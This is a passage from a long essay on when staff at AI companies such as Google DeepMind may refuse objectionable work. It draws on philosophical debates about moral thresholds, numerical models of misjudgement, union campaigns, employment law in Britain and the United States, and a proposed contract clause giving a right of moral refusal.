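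The same reasoning applies to an employee who has promised to do her job. For an ordinary assignment, the promise outweighs a mild objection. As the wrong grows, so does her duty not to help with it, until that duty outweighs the promise. This gives her a threshold that nobody had to invent, although Moore's principle doesn't determine where it is.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a threshold can be fixed, or it can rise with the wrongness of the act, so that it takes far more to justify stepping on a baby than stepping on a snail. Critics also worry that a theory with a rising threshold may give exactly the same advice as a consequentialist theory that gives extra weight to a person's own acts. This is a serious problem for a philosopher who wants to keep the two theories apart, but it need not matter to an engineer who gets sensible advice from both.

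Another reply to the charge of arbitrariness is that the line is merely vague. Nobody can name the exact number of grains that makes a heap, even though one is clearly too few and a million are clearly enough. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* rejects this reply in the debate about which beings matter morally and how much. It argues that crossing a threshold makes only a moderate difference, and that large differences between two beings on opposite sides come from how far each is from the line. If the same is true of refusal, an engineer should treat projects just above and just below her line almost alike. She can then admit that she might reasonably have drawn the line somewhat higher or lower.

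Thresholds can also limit the freedom to refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people may no longer be permitted to put their own commitments first when doing so would have awful consequences. Suppose an engineer who opposes all military work is the only person who understands a fault in an air-defence system, and missiles will hit a city tonight unless someone repairs the fault. She should repair it even if her objection is sincere.

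### Norcross on right and wrong by degrees

Moore keeps the idea of a line and tries to explain it, whereas the American philosopher Alastair Norcross thinks that utilitarians should give up the line between right and wrong altogether. In *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism*, Norcross (2006) imagines a rich man who has a duty to give 10 per cent of his income to charity. Each additional 1 per cent is the same amount of money, whether he goes from 8 to 9 per cent, from 9 to 10 or from 11 to 12. Yet under a rule with a line at 10 per cent, the step from 9 to 10 matters most, because only that step turns a wrong act into a right one.

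Norcross then adds a second donor. Suppose the duty is to give $10,000. Smith is wavering between $10,000 and $9,000, and Jones between $9,000 and $7,999. If the $10,000 threshold had any importance of its own, persuading Smith to give the larger amount would be more urgent, because Smith might otherwise fall below it. No utilitarian would agree, because persuading Jones raises one dollar more for the poor.

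The same mistake is easy to make in safety testing. Suppose a developer calls a police model acceptable if it wrongly flags fewer than 1,000 people a year. One team could reduce the number from 1,010 to 990, and another could reduce it from 900 to 800. The second team would spare 100 people and the first only 20, but the threshold makes the first team's work look more important because that work turns a failure into a pass.

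Norcross holds that morality ranks a person's options and measures how much better one is than another, and that there is no further fact about which option is right. He thinks the ranking can still guide people. Someone who learns that cauliflower is much healthier than pizza has a strong reason to choose it, and a weaker one if the difference is small, even though nobody has commanded her to eat either. An engineer could compare doing the work, objecting and resigning in the same way, and choose the best option without asking at what point refusal becomes justified.

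Norcross limits his argument to theories that judge acts by their consequences. He points out that many deontological duties do not come in degrees, because a person either keeps a promise or does not. His argument applies directly to an engineer who fears an accident, since expected harm comes in degrees. A binary threshold suits the duty not to sign a false test report, which an engineer either keeps or breaks.

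In *Morality by degrees*, Norcross (2020) allows that even utilitarians may need clear lines in everyday life, because many people find it easier to follow simple commands than to think about reasons of varying strength. His answer about the nature of right and wrong may therefore differ from his answer about how a company or an employee should make decisions.

Lawlor (2009), in *The rejection of scalar consequentialism*, argues that Norcross has not shown that every threshold must be arbitrary. Lawlor thinks the charity example shows only that consequentialists do not care whether an act is permissible. Lawlor also thinks that abolishing the word "ought" would weaken morality's guidance more than Norcross admits. Shelly Kagan, in *Is Norcross Right about Right*, also finds the arguments against a standard of rightness unpersuasive. Norcross reports in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*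 that Elinor Mason worries his approach leaves too little room for blame and responsibility.

Mason's worry is the most relevant one for staff. If an engineer knowingly helps a government hunt down its critics, her colleagues want to say that she acted wrongly, not only that she had better options. But blame comes in degrees, so it does not require a sharp line. Most plausibly, some refusals are clearly justified and some clearly are not, with a grey area between them in which nobody deserves much blame for deciding either way.

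### The dispute at Google DeepMind

Demis Hassabis and Turner disagree about whether anyone can draw such lines far in advance. In *The Infinity Machine*, Hassabis says it is unrealistic to write bright-line principles years ahead, because "you'll probably draw the lines in the wrong places". He says people dealing with a technology whose consequences nobody knows have to adapt, and he hopes they can do so while keeping their values.

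In an interview about military AI, he said that Google's principles had not changed, because the fundamental one had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

Turner answers that this is not a principle. "A principle is something you commit to in advance," he writes, so that you cannot talk yourself out of it when the benefits seem to outweigh the harms. He also points out that Hassabis co-wrote the 2025 announcement of the new principles, which dropped the old bans, and so could not say that nothing had changed. Turner raised this discrepancy in an internal discussion channel on his last day. By his account, many colleagues were disappointed.

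Hassabis can defend part of his statement. Google's 2018 principles contained a list of banned applications and a test of benefits against risks, and Google kept the test. But staff had relied mainly on the list, because it named things Google would not do. Removing it changed what they could predict about the company's decisions.

The history of the list also partly supports Hassabis's view on drawing lines. When Google wrote the list in 2018, it had a different kind of product in mind. Few people expected that a company would soon sell one general-purpose model to schools, hospitals and armies. Injuring people is not the main purpose of such a model, so the old ban on weapons with that purpose might have permitted the classified agreement of 2026 even if Google had kept the ban.

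Turner's own proposal suggests a way to deal with this. He wrote it a few weeks before the agreement, when he knew which product and customer it had to cover. It exempted systems that shoot down incoming missiles, and it let the chief scientist and a large majority of the review board retire either of the two limits if Congress passed substantial legislation on these uses. Google could therefore change the rules, but not merely because a customer had made a good offer.

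His proposal was also less rigid than his definition of a principle. It required "appropriate human control" over each attack and left people to judge what was appropriate for each use. In April he signed the staff letter that asked Google to refuse all classified work. He did not think this was the right line, but he thought it was better than none.

Turner and Hassabis therefore disagree more about who should exercise judgement, and when, than about whether it is necessary. Hassabis would trust experienced people to judge each case as it arises. Turner would have them settle the most important limits beforehand and make those limits hard to change during a negotiation. Turner has the better argument about the negotiation, because that is when the negotiators have most to lose by refusing. Hassabis is right that a limit written today may not fit the products of 2030, which is a good reason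 to set a date for revising it.

### A case just below the line

A binary rule works badly when people cannot measure gravity exactly. Suppose gravity runs from 0, for a harmless project, to 1, for an atrocity, and an engineer refuses anything above 0.6. If a project's true gravity is 0.55, her rule says she should do the work. But she can only estimate gravity, and if her errors follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, she has about a 31% chance of wrongly refusing.

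The line is 0.05 above the true value, or half a standard deviation. The chance that an estimate falls above it is about 31 per cent. Nearly one time in three, she refuses work that her own rule allows. The chance depends on how far the project is from the line:

| True gravity | Right decision under the rule | Chance that she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Do the work | 0.1% |
| 0.4 | Do the work | 2% |
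| 0.5 | Do the work | 16% |
| 0.55 | Do the work | 31% |
| 0.65 | Refuse | 69% |
| 0.8 | Refuse | 98% |

The rule is very reliable in clear cases but poor in close ones. She could make fewer mistaken refusals by refusing only when her estimate exceeds 0.7, which would reduce the chance of one to about 7 per cent when a project's true gravity is 0.55. But when the true gravity is 0.65 and she should refuse, she would do the work 69 per cent of the time.

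Asking colleagues is a better remedy. If three people who judge as well as she does make independent estimates, and she averages them with her own, the typical error falls by half to 0.05. The chance of a mistaken refusal in the 0.55 case drops to about 16 per cent. The improvement will be smaller if the errors are correlated.

A graded response limits the damage from misjudgement. Suppose an engineer responds in proportion to her estimate of how grave a project is, so that 0.55 calls for a firm objection and 0.65 for a slightly firmer one. Her average error is then about 0.08 on the scale, however grave the project is. She will seldom get the response exactly right, but a small misjudgement is unlikely to swing her from full cooperation to refusal.

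Binary thresholds work better in clear cases. At a true gravity of 0.3, a binary rule is wrong about once in 700 cases, while a proportional response is usually slightly too strong or too weak. This suggests using binary thresholds for wrongs that are easy to recognise and graded responses for the rest.

### A company that gets slightly worse each year

Lines are also useful against gradual change. Suppose an employee sets her line at a gravity of 0.6, and her company's work starts at 0.3 when she joins and rises by 0.05 a year. The work reaches her line after six years and passes it in the seventh. If she compares the work with her line every year, she will leave at about the right time.

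Now suppose she compares each year only with the last, and decides she would leave if the company became worse by at least 0.1 in a single year. It becomes worse by only 0.05 each year, so she never leaves, even after 14 years, when the company has reached 1, the worst possible level.

A graded response does not protect her if she makes the same comparison. Each step is small, so she would make the same mild objection 14 times. With either kind of threshold, she needs to judge the company's present conduct against a fixed scale, and the simplest way to do that is to write down what the company did and promised when she joined.

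Google's policy on weapons changed in a few larger steps. Google had already removed its bans by the spring of 2026, so an employee who compared the classified agreement only with the rules then in force could say that it broke no ban. An employee who had joined because of the 2018 list and compared the agreement with that list would have seen a much larger change.

Uncertain estimates make gradual decline harder to handle. Suppose the employee estimates the company's gravity when she joins and once a year afterwards, with the same error of 0.1, and leaves the first time an estimate exceeds 0.6. If the errors are independent, there is a 47 per cent chance that she leaves before the company reaches the threshold. She can reduce this risk by requiring two high estimates in a row, or by treating the first as a reason to object and look for more evidence.

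### A few fixed lines and a ladder

These results favour a mixed rule. An employee fixes a few lines for the clearest and gravest wrongs, and responds to everything else by degrees. One engineer's lines might be these:

- She will not knowingly help anyone attack civilians or imprison people for their race or religion.
- She will not work on a weapon that selects and attacks people without human control.
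- She will not falsify or conceal a safety result.

If a project crosses one of these lines, she declines the work, however large the promised benefits. Another engineer might think that some autonomous weapons could spare civilians, and so leave out the second line. Each engineer needs only a handful of lines, because a person with 40 absolute rules will soon find that two of them conflict.

For other projects, she uses a ladder made from the ordinary forms of refusal:

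| Estimated gravity | Response |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Do the work |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Do the work, but object in writing |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Ask for a safeguard or another assignment, and set a date for the answer |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Decline the task |
| Above 0.8 | Move away from the whole stream of work, or resign if that is impossible |

For the project with a true gravity of 0.55, the right response is to ask for a safeguard or another assignment. She still has a 31 per cent chance of judging it to be above 0.6, but if she does, she will nearly always decline one task and keep her job. Her chance of being within one step of the right response is above 99 per cent.

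The seriousness of the harm is only a starting point for choosing how to object. An objector who would do the most harmful part of the work herself should consider the next stronger response. If she is a safety tester whose managers listen to her, leaving may make things worse, so she has a reason to keep objecting for longer before she goes.

She should also decide how to change her lines. She could make one stricter immediately but wait three months before relaxing one, by which time the manager who wanted it relaxed will probably have found someone else. An exception for real emergencies is reasonable, since keeping a rule does not justify allowing a disaster. To avoid misusing the exception, she can require herself to first convince someone who shares the line and gains nothing from the project.

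### The rule in three cases

In 2018, engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an air gap because they objected to the military contracts it would help Google win, not to the feature itself, so their case was not near any of the three fixed lines. Someone who opposes helping the government wage war might put this work at 0.65, and under the ladder would decline it. Someone who accepts most defence work might put it at 0.1 and would build the feature. The engineers declined the task and stayed at Google. If they had thought resignation was the only honest way to refuse, they might have built the feature and said nothing.

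A line is much more useful when it refers to something the employee can observe. If Turner's line is that he will not help build autonomous weapons, he could not tell whether Google had crossed it, because the reported agreement does not show how the Pentagon uses the models. If his line is that he will not work for a company that supplies an army without binding limits on such weapons, Google crossed it on 27 April 2026, judging by the reported terms.

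He had also responded gradually, campaigning inside the company for months before he resigned. He says he realised in February that he might do better safety work elsewhere, but thinks he would have stayed a few more months if Google had not signed the agreement. His doubts had been growing for some time, and the agreement determined when he acted on them. Under the mixed rule, a colleague with the same doubts but no such line could have stayed and declined any work on the classified version.

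Robert O'Callahan, the chip-tools engineer who thought AI was progressing too fast, had no comparable event to react to. Nobody was attacking civilians or hiding a test result, so his work did not cross a fixed line. If he put the danger at 0.7, then under the ladder he would decline the tasks that speed up AI and continue with others. But he had found no practical way to do that at Google, so he could decline them only by resigning. Under the same ladder, a colleague who put the danger at 0.3 could send a memo and keep designing chips.

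### Where the mixed rule can fail

O'Callahan's case shows that a graded threshold works only if the employer provides options between objecting and leaving. At a company that builds one model for every customer, an employee may be unable to decline a single task, and the graded rule then leaves the same two choices as the binary one, doing the work or leaving.

The numbers can also mislead. Nobody can measure injustice precisely, and a single scale combines things that may not be comparable. A certain but minor breach of privacy and a remote chance of mass death might both score 0.5. An engineer who wants to keep her job can score a project at 0.58 and believe she has judged it rigorously. The figures are useful for showing how errors behave, but in a real decision she would do better to compare the project with cases she has already thought about.

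The ladder has four arbitrary boundaries where the binary rule had one, as Alexander could also point out, but a mistake at any of them matters less. An engineer who wrongly rates a project 0.39 instead of 0.41 writes a memo when she should have asked for a safeguard, and she can correct the mistake the following week.

A more serious danger is that people stay on the lower steps indefinitely. They can always write another memo or request another meeting, and they may feel they have done their part while the work goes on. Turner was still waiting for a verdict on his proposal when Google signed the agreement. The middle step of the ladder therefore includes a deadline for an answer. If it passes without one, the objector moves up a step, even if the project has become no worse.

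Fixed lines can also give false comfort. A person may choose only lines that her employer is unlikely to approach, and then take pride in never having crossed one. Managers who know her lines can keep the part of a project she would refuse away from her and give her the rest. She can guard against both problems by asking a colleague who knows the company's plans which of her lines the company might cross in the coming year.

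## A right to refuse inside AI companies

Staff at Google DeepMind in London are campaigning for a right to refuse individual tasks without losing their jobs. They hope to secure it through a union. Their demand raises the questions of what developers and the law already offer objectors and what a workable right would look like.

### The union campaign at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind staff began to organise in February 2025, after Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons, according to a WIRED report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). In spring 2026, 98 per cent of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) members who voted at DeepMind backed a bid for recognition, which would require Google to negotiate with the union. The CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) dates the vote to May, while Engadget's *Google’s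 Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* dates it to April.

Google pointed out that its wider staff had not voted, as Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. WIRED gave no membership figures, so the 98 per cent vote shows only agreement among members. A union can apply for recognition with 10 per cent of the workers it wants to represent, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Lowering the bar*.

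The members asked Google to end military use by the United States and Israel, restore its old pledge, create an independent ethics body and give each employee what the CWU calls a "right of moral refusal". In *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026), one employee told The National that the company had ignored earlier petitions and that staff who raised the matter at company meetings got only "non-answers".

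On 19 May Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reported that this opened a period of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend. The talks failed, and John Chadfield of the CWU said management had treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". A Google DeepMind spokesperson, Tom Hewett, replied that the company had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides of the question.

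On 12 November the CWU and another union, Unite, applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order a ballot. The committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) lists an earlier application by the same unions concerning Google UK. Steinhorn reported that the ballot was still to come as of 1 December.

Until April 2026, a union needed a majority of the votes cast and the support of 40 per cent of the whole group to win a ballot. A majority of the votes is now enough, according to the government's *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*. Steinhorn puts the group at 1,200, so the old rule would have required at least 480 votes in favour. Under the new rule, 251 votes would be enough if 500 people voted.

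The organisers can still lose. In November, staff at the British offices of Rockstar Games, which makes Grand Theft Auto, rejected a union by 1,163 votes to 381, according to Engadget's *Workers at GTA 6 studio Rockstar Games vote overwhelmingly against union recognition*. Some Google staff may also prefer a union with more conventional aims, such as Prospect, which wants a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI. Google agreed on 2 November to let Prospect recruit in its British offices, according to Stan (2026), *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*.

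### What a ballot could win

Even a large victory would not oblige Google to discuss a right to refuse. Under the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992*, a union that wins recognition through the committee can bargain over "pay, hours and holidays", and over other subjects only if the employer agrees. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reports that Google used almost the same words when it declined voluntary recognition in May. Staff told Steinhorn that management now argues they may not bargain over which contracts or technologies they work on. That reading of the statute is sound, but Google could still agree to bargain over more.

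If Google will not agree, the union could call a strike, but its legal protection would depend on the demand. British law protects strikes over terms of employment but not strikes that are mainly political. In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), a broadcasting union threatened to block the broadcast of the Cup Final to South Africa in protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning added that it might have been one if the union had asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts. By that reasoning, a strike by DeepMind staff for a right to refuse would be more likely to be protected than a strike to end the Pentagon agreement. Protection would still not be certain, because later judges warned that a union cannot turn a political dispute into an employment dispute just by asking for a clause.

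### What developers offer now

When Microsoft bid for the Pentagon's JEDI contract in 2018, Brad Smith told employees that the company would support anyone who wanted to work on a different project or team, for whatever reason. This was generous in that nobody had to prove a moral conviction. But Smith offered help finding another post without giving employees a right to one, and he did not say what would happen to someone who found none.

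Google tells staff to raise concerns through dedicated channels and prohibits retaliation against those who do, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI and Anthropic also have procedures for reporting safety concerns. Staff can use these procedures to bring a problem to managers, but the procedures do not determine whether they must continue the work in the meantime. None of the three companies appears to have published a rule that lets staff decline a project on moral grounds. Individual managers may well allow an engineer to decline, but she cannot know this before asking.

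### Contract clauses on criticism

Objectors also need to be free to explain why they object. In September 2026 Andreas Kirsch formally complained to Google DeepMind about a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024, which he said "forbids any criticism forever". He says nothing changed. He resigned, and on 21 October he published the clause. Sofia Liguori told the BBC about hers the same day. Dozens of British staff then discussed the matter on an internal messaging platform, and some posted an emoji that read "1984", according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

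On 30 October a Google executive promised not to enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said that new contracts no longer restricted criticism after employment ends. New employees were still restricted while they worked there, and existing staff still had their old contracts. Staff wanted Google to remove the clause from those contracts too, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*. Steinhorn reports that by December Google was considering amending them. An amendment would protect staff much more than the promise, which a later executive could withdraw as easily as Google withdrew its 2018 list of banned applications.

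British law limited the clause, because a contract cannot prevent a worker from making a protected disclosure, such as a report of a crime or a danger to health. But most moral criticism of a lawful contract is not a protected disclosure, and few employees will risk a lawsuit to find out what is protected. Liguori told Steinhorn that no other leading laboratory has such a restrictive clause. OpenAI once came close. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI released them from the promise after the report.

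### What the law protects

AI-specific laws mostly protect people who disclose a danger. An engineer who reports a problem and keeps working is often better protected than one who reports it and stops working.

| Law | Protects disclosing? | Protects refusing? |
|---|---|---|
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Yes, for crimes, legal breaches and dangers to health or safety, among other things | Only when someone faces serious and imminent danger |
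| UK Equality Act 2010 | Only complaints of discrimination | Sometimes, if the refusal rests on a protected belief |
| US Civil Rights Act 1964 | Only complaints of discrimination | Sometimes, for religious and similar convictions |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) | Yes, for certain safety staff | No |
| EU whistleblower directive, which the AI Act extends to breaches of that act | Yes | No |
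| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in 2025 | It would | Not in the version introduced |

The British rule on imminent danger can cover danger to the public. In 1999 an appeal tribunal held that it could protect a chef who had refused to cook food he thought unsafe for customers. The rule might protect an engineer who refuses to switch off a hospital system's safeguards immediately, but it could not protect one who fears what a model will do years later.

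#### Belief in British law

The Equality Act forbids employers to discriminate over philosophical as well as religious belief. Tribunals decide what counts by the criteria in *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), the case of a manager who said his employer had made him redundant because of his convictions about climate change:

- The person genuinely holds the belief.
- It is a belief, not an opinion based on the information available at present.
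- It concerns a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour.
- It is cogent, serious, cohesive and important.
- It is worthy of respect in a democratic society and compatible with human dignity and the rights of others.

An engineer who holds that machines must never decide to kill has a good chance of meeting these criteria. One who thinks current models are too unreliable for the Pentagon probably fails the second, because a better model would change her mind. Andrew McClintock, a Sheffield magistrate, lost his appeal in 2007 for a similar reason. He did not want to hear cases in which he might have to place a child with a same-sex couple, and argued that there was too little research on how such children fared. The tribunal held that this was an opinion about the evidence. The rule may suit discrimination law, but here it oddly favours an engineer who would not reconsider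 her view over one who would.

An employer may require an engineer to do work that conflicts with her protected belief if the requirement is a proportionate way of pursuing a legitimate aim. Lillian Ladele, a Christian registrar in London, refused to conduct civil partnerships and lost in the Court of Appeal and in the European Court of Human Rights. Her council's aim was to treat same-sex couples equally. That aim would not apply to an engineer who refuses to work on a military contract, so her employer would need another justification, such as having nobody else to do the work.

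#### The United States

A religious objector may be better protected in the United States than in Britain, even though American employers can usually dismiss staff at will. The Civil Rights Act requires employers to accommodate religious practice unless doing so causes undue hardship. In *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), which concerned a postal worker who would not deliver parcels on Sundays, the Supreme Court held that the hardship must be substantial in the context of the business. Federal guidelines extend this protection to moral convictions that a person holds as strongly as others hold religious ones. Political opinions do not qualify, and an employer would probably describe most objections to a Pentagon contract as political.

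California's AI law covers only employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report a danger of catastrophe, defined as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the law offers little to someone worried about a military customer. Californians who refuse to break a law must rely on the state's older labour code.

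Congress has protected refusal in other industries. A nuclear worker may refuse to break nuclear safety laws if she first tells her employer what is illegal about the task. Lawmakers could add a similar protection to the AI bill, though it would not help anyone who objects to lawful work.

### The employer's case against a right to refuse

An AI company has good reasons to resist a general right to refuse. Hospitals and armies need to know that somebody will answer when a system fails, and no company can guarantee that if its engineers may stop work whenever they have a moral objection. Some Pentagon officials already doubted Google in 2026 because its staff had protested before. A customer that fears another withdrawal may choose a supplier with fewer scruples, and then the people who objected will have no influence over how that customer uses AI.

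The right would also protect convictions that most of DeepMind's organisers would dislike. One engineer might refuse to build filters against racist abuse because he regards them as censorship. Another might refuse to support an abortion clinic. Managers would spend their time deciding which objections of conscience were acceptable, and might quietly stop hiring people who seemed likely to object.

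Finally, an employer can say that staff who knew about its customers when they joined are free to leave. On this view, a right to refuse lets well-paid employees keep their salaries while leaving the work they find distasteful to colleagues.

The argument about choice is weaker for staff who joined under Google's 2018 principles or whose visas depend on the job. The argument about reliability is strong for sudden walkouts, but a company can plan for a refusal with notice. The problem of unwelcome convictions is harder to solve, and any clause needs a limit to deal with it.

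### A refusal clause

A contract could include terms like these:

- An employee may decline work for a particular customer, use or system by stating in writing what she will not do and her moral reason.
- She may stop at once, unless stopping would put someone in immediate danger, and she gives her successor the information needed to take over.
- The company does not judge whether she is right. It may reject the request only if it can show that she is insincere, or that her refusal would deny people a service because of their race, religion, sex or similar characteristics.
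- The company keeps her on the same pay for six months while it looks for other suitable work. If it finds none, it may end her employment with severance pay, but not for misconduct.
- The terms also cover contractors, whose agencies must not penalise them for refusing.

The last term matters because contractors who label data have the least power to negotiate an exception. The six months are a compromise, and a start-up with ten employees might be able to afford only one month.

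Under these terms, the engineer who objects to filters against abuse could decline to work on them. The one who objects to abortion could not refuse to maintain a clinic's system if he were the only person able to keep it running, because that would cut off the clinic's patients and leave someone in danger. Ordinarily, a colleague could take over.

#### Who judges sincerity

A panel that questions objectors will tend to believe the articulate ones, as the US Supreme Court feared in *Gillette*. Britain's Abortion Act offers a simpler model. Anyone who relies on its conscience clause has to prove the objection, but in Scotland a sworn statement is enough. A company could likewise accept a signed statement unless it has evidence that the objection is insincere, for example that the employee asked for the same transfer a month earlier because she disliked the hours.

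A company should not reject an objector's request because another person with similar beliefs would do the work. Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, quit his job at an Indiana foundry company after it moved him to a department that made tank turrets. Another Witness there saw nothing wrong with the work. In *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981), the Supreme Court held that this did not count against Thomas, and that the state could not deny him unemployment benefits.

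#### When many people refuse

Suppose a company has 30 engineers working on a military version of a model and needs 24 of them. If five refuse, the company can manage without them. If 12 refuse, it is six short and must recruit, delay the work or give up the contract.

The company could prevent this by capping refusals at six, but then the seventh objector would have to do the work only because she spoke too late. A cap would also encourage undecided staff to refuse early, before it was reached. Advance notice is a better safeguard. The company could announce a contract a month before work starts and ask who will not take part, so that it learns about the 12 objectors before promising the customer anything. If a customer insists on secrecy, the company could at least describe the type of work.

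Keeping 12 people on full pay for six months would cost £1.2 million if each costs £200,000 a year. A company with a $200 million contract can afford that. If it cannot find six replacements who know what the contract involves and are willing to work on it, the obstacle is a lack of volunteers rather than a veto the clause gives objectors over the customer.

#### Safety-critical staff

For people in safety roles, the right to refuse needs to depend on the task. A tester must always be free to refuse to sign a report she believes is false or misleading. She should not be able to block a release by refusing to test it, so the company may give the tests to someone else.

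The difficult case is a tester who opposes a military contract that the company will carry out anyway. If she leaves immediately, soldiers and bystanders may depend on a model that nobody competent has checked. The company could fairly ask her to stay until a successor arrives, but for no more than perhaps 30 days, so that managers cannot keep her there by never hiring one. Someone on duty during an emergency should finish the shift. Neither rule should compel anyone to take part directly in an attack.

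#### Whether objectors should bear a cost

If refusing has no downside, some people will claim a moral objection to avoid dull work, but if the downside is large, only the rich and the irreplaceable will refuse. West Germany chose a middle course in 1984. It stopped questioning most objectors to military service in person and made their civilian service a third longer than a soldier's, treating their acceptance of the extra months as evidence of conviction.

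A company can similarly give an objector enough extra night shifts to make up for the work her colleagues have taken over. A pay cut or a bar on promotion would go further, because it would punish her without helping her team. She may still lose a bonus that depends on finishing the project.

#### Three earlier objectors

The clause would have suited the Google engineers who refused to build an air gap in 2018, because the company had plenty of other work for them and their managers would have had to respond to a written refusal. Robert O'Callahan would have gained less, because almost every job he could find at Google helped speed up AI. The clause would have given him six months to look for another job, then severance pay.

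A right to decline one's own tasks cannot satisfy an employee who wants the whole company to stop military work, and it would have done almost nothing for Liguori. Nobody had asked her to work on a military contract, and she objected to belonging to the company. In HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, she says that petitions were not enough and that staff should have gone on strike in 2026.

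### Transfers that quiet dissent

A clause that lets employees refuse work on grounds of conscience may be useful to the employer. Once the objectors have moved to other teams, the project continues with people who do not mind it, and managers hear fewer complaints.

Suppose a team of 50 includes ten objectors, and the customer starts to misuse the model. Each objector has a 10 per cent chance of noticing and raising the alarm, and each of the other 40 has a 1 per cent chance. If they act independently, there is a 77 per cent chance that at least one person raises the alarm. If the company transfers the ten objectors to work they accept and replaces them with people like the other 40, the chance falls to about 39 per cent, and the misuse is more likely to continue.

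Staff who transfer could keep the right to raise concerns about the old project, but they will soon know little about it. Every quarter, the company could also tell all staff and whoever reviews its contracts how many people have declined each project, without naming them. A reviewer who learns that 12 out of 30 engineers have turned down a contract has a reason to look at it again. But if the reviewer is an executive whose bonus depends on the contract, the number may change nothing. DeepMind's organisers have asked for an independent ethics body as well as a right to refuse. The two work better together, because a right to refuse by itself protects the objector, but protecting the people on whom the customer uses the model also requires someone with the power to act on the objection.
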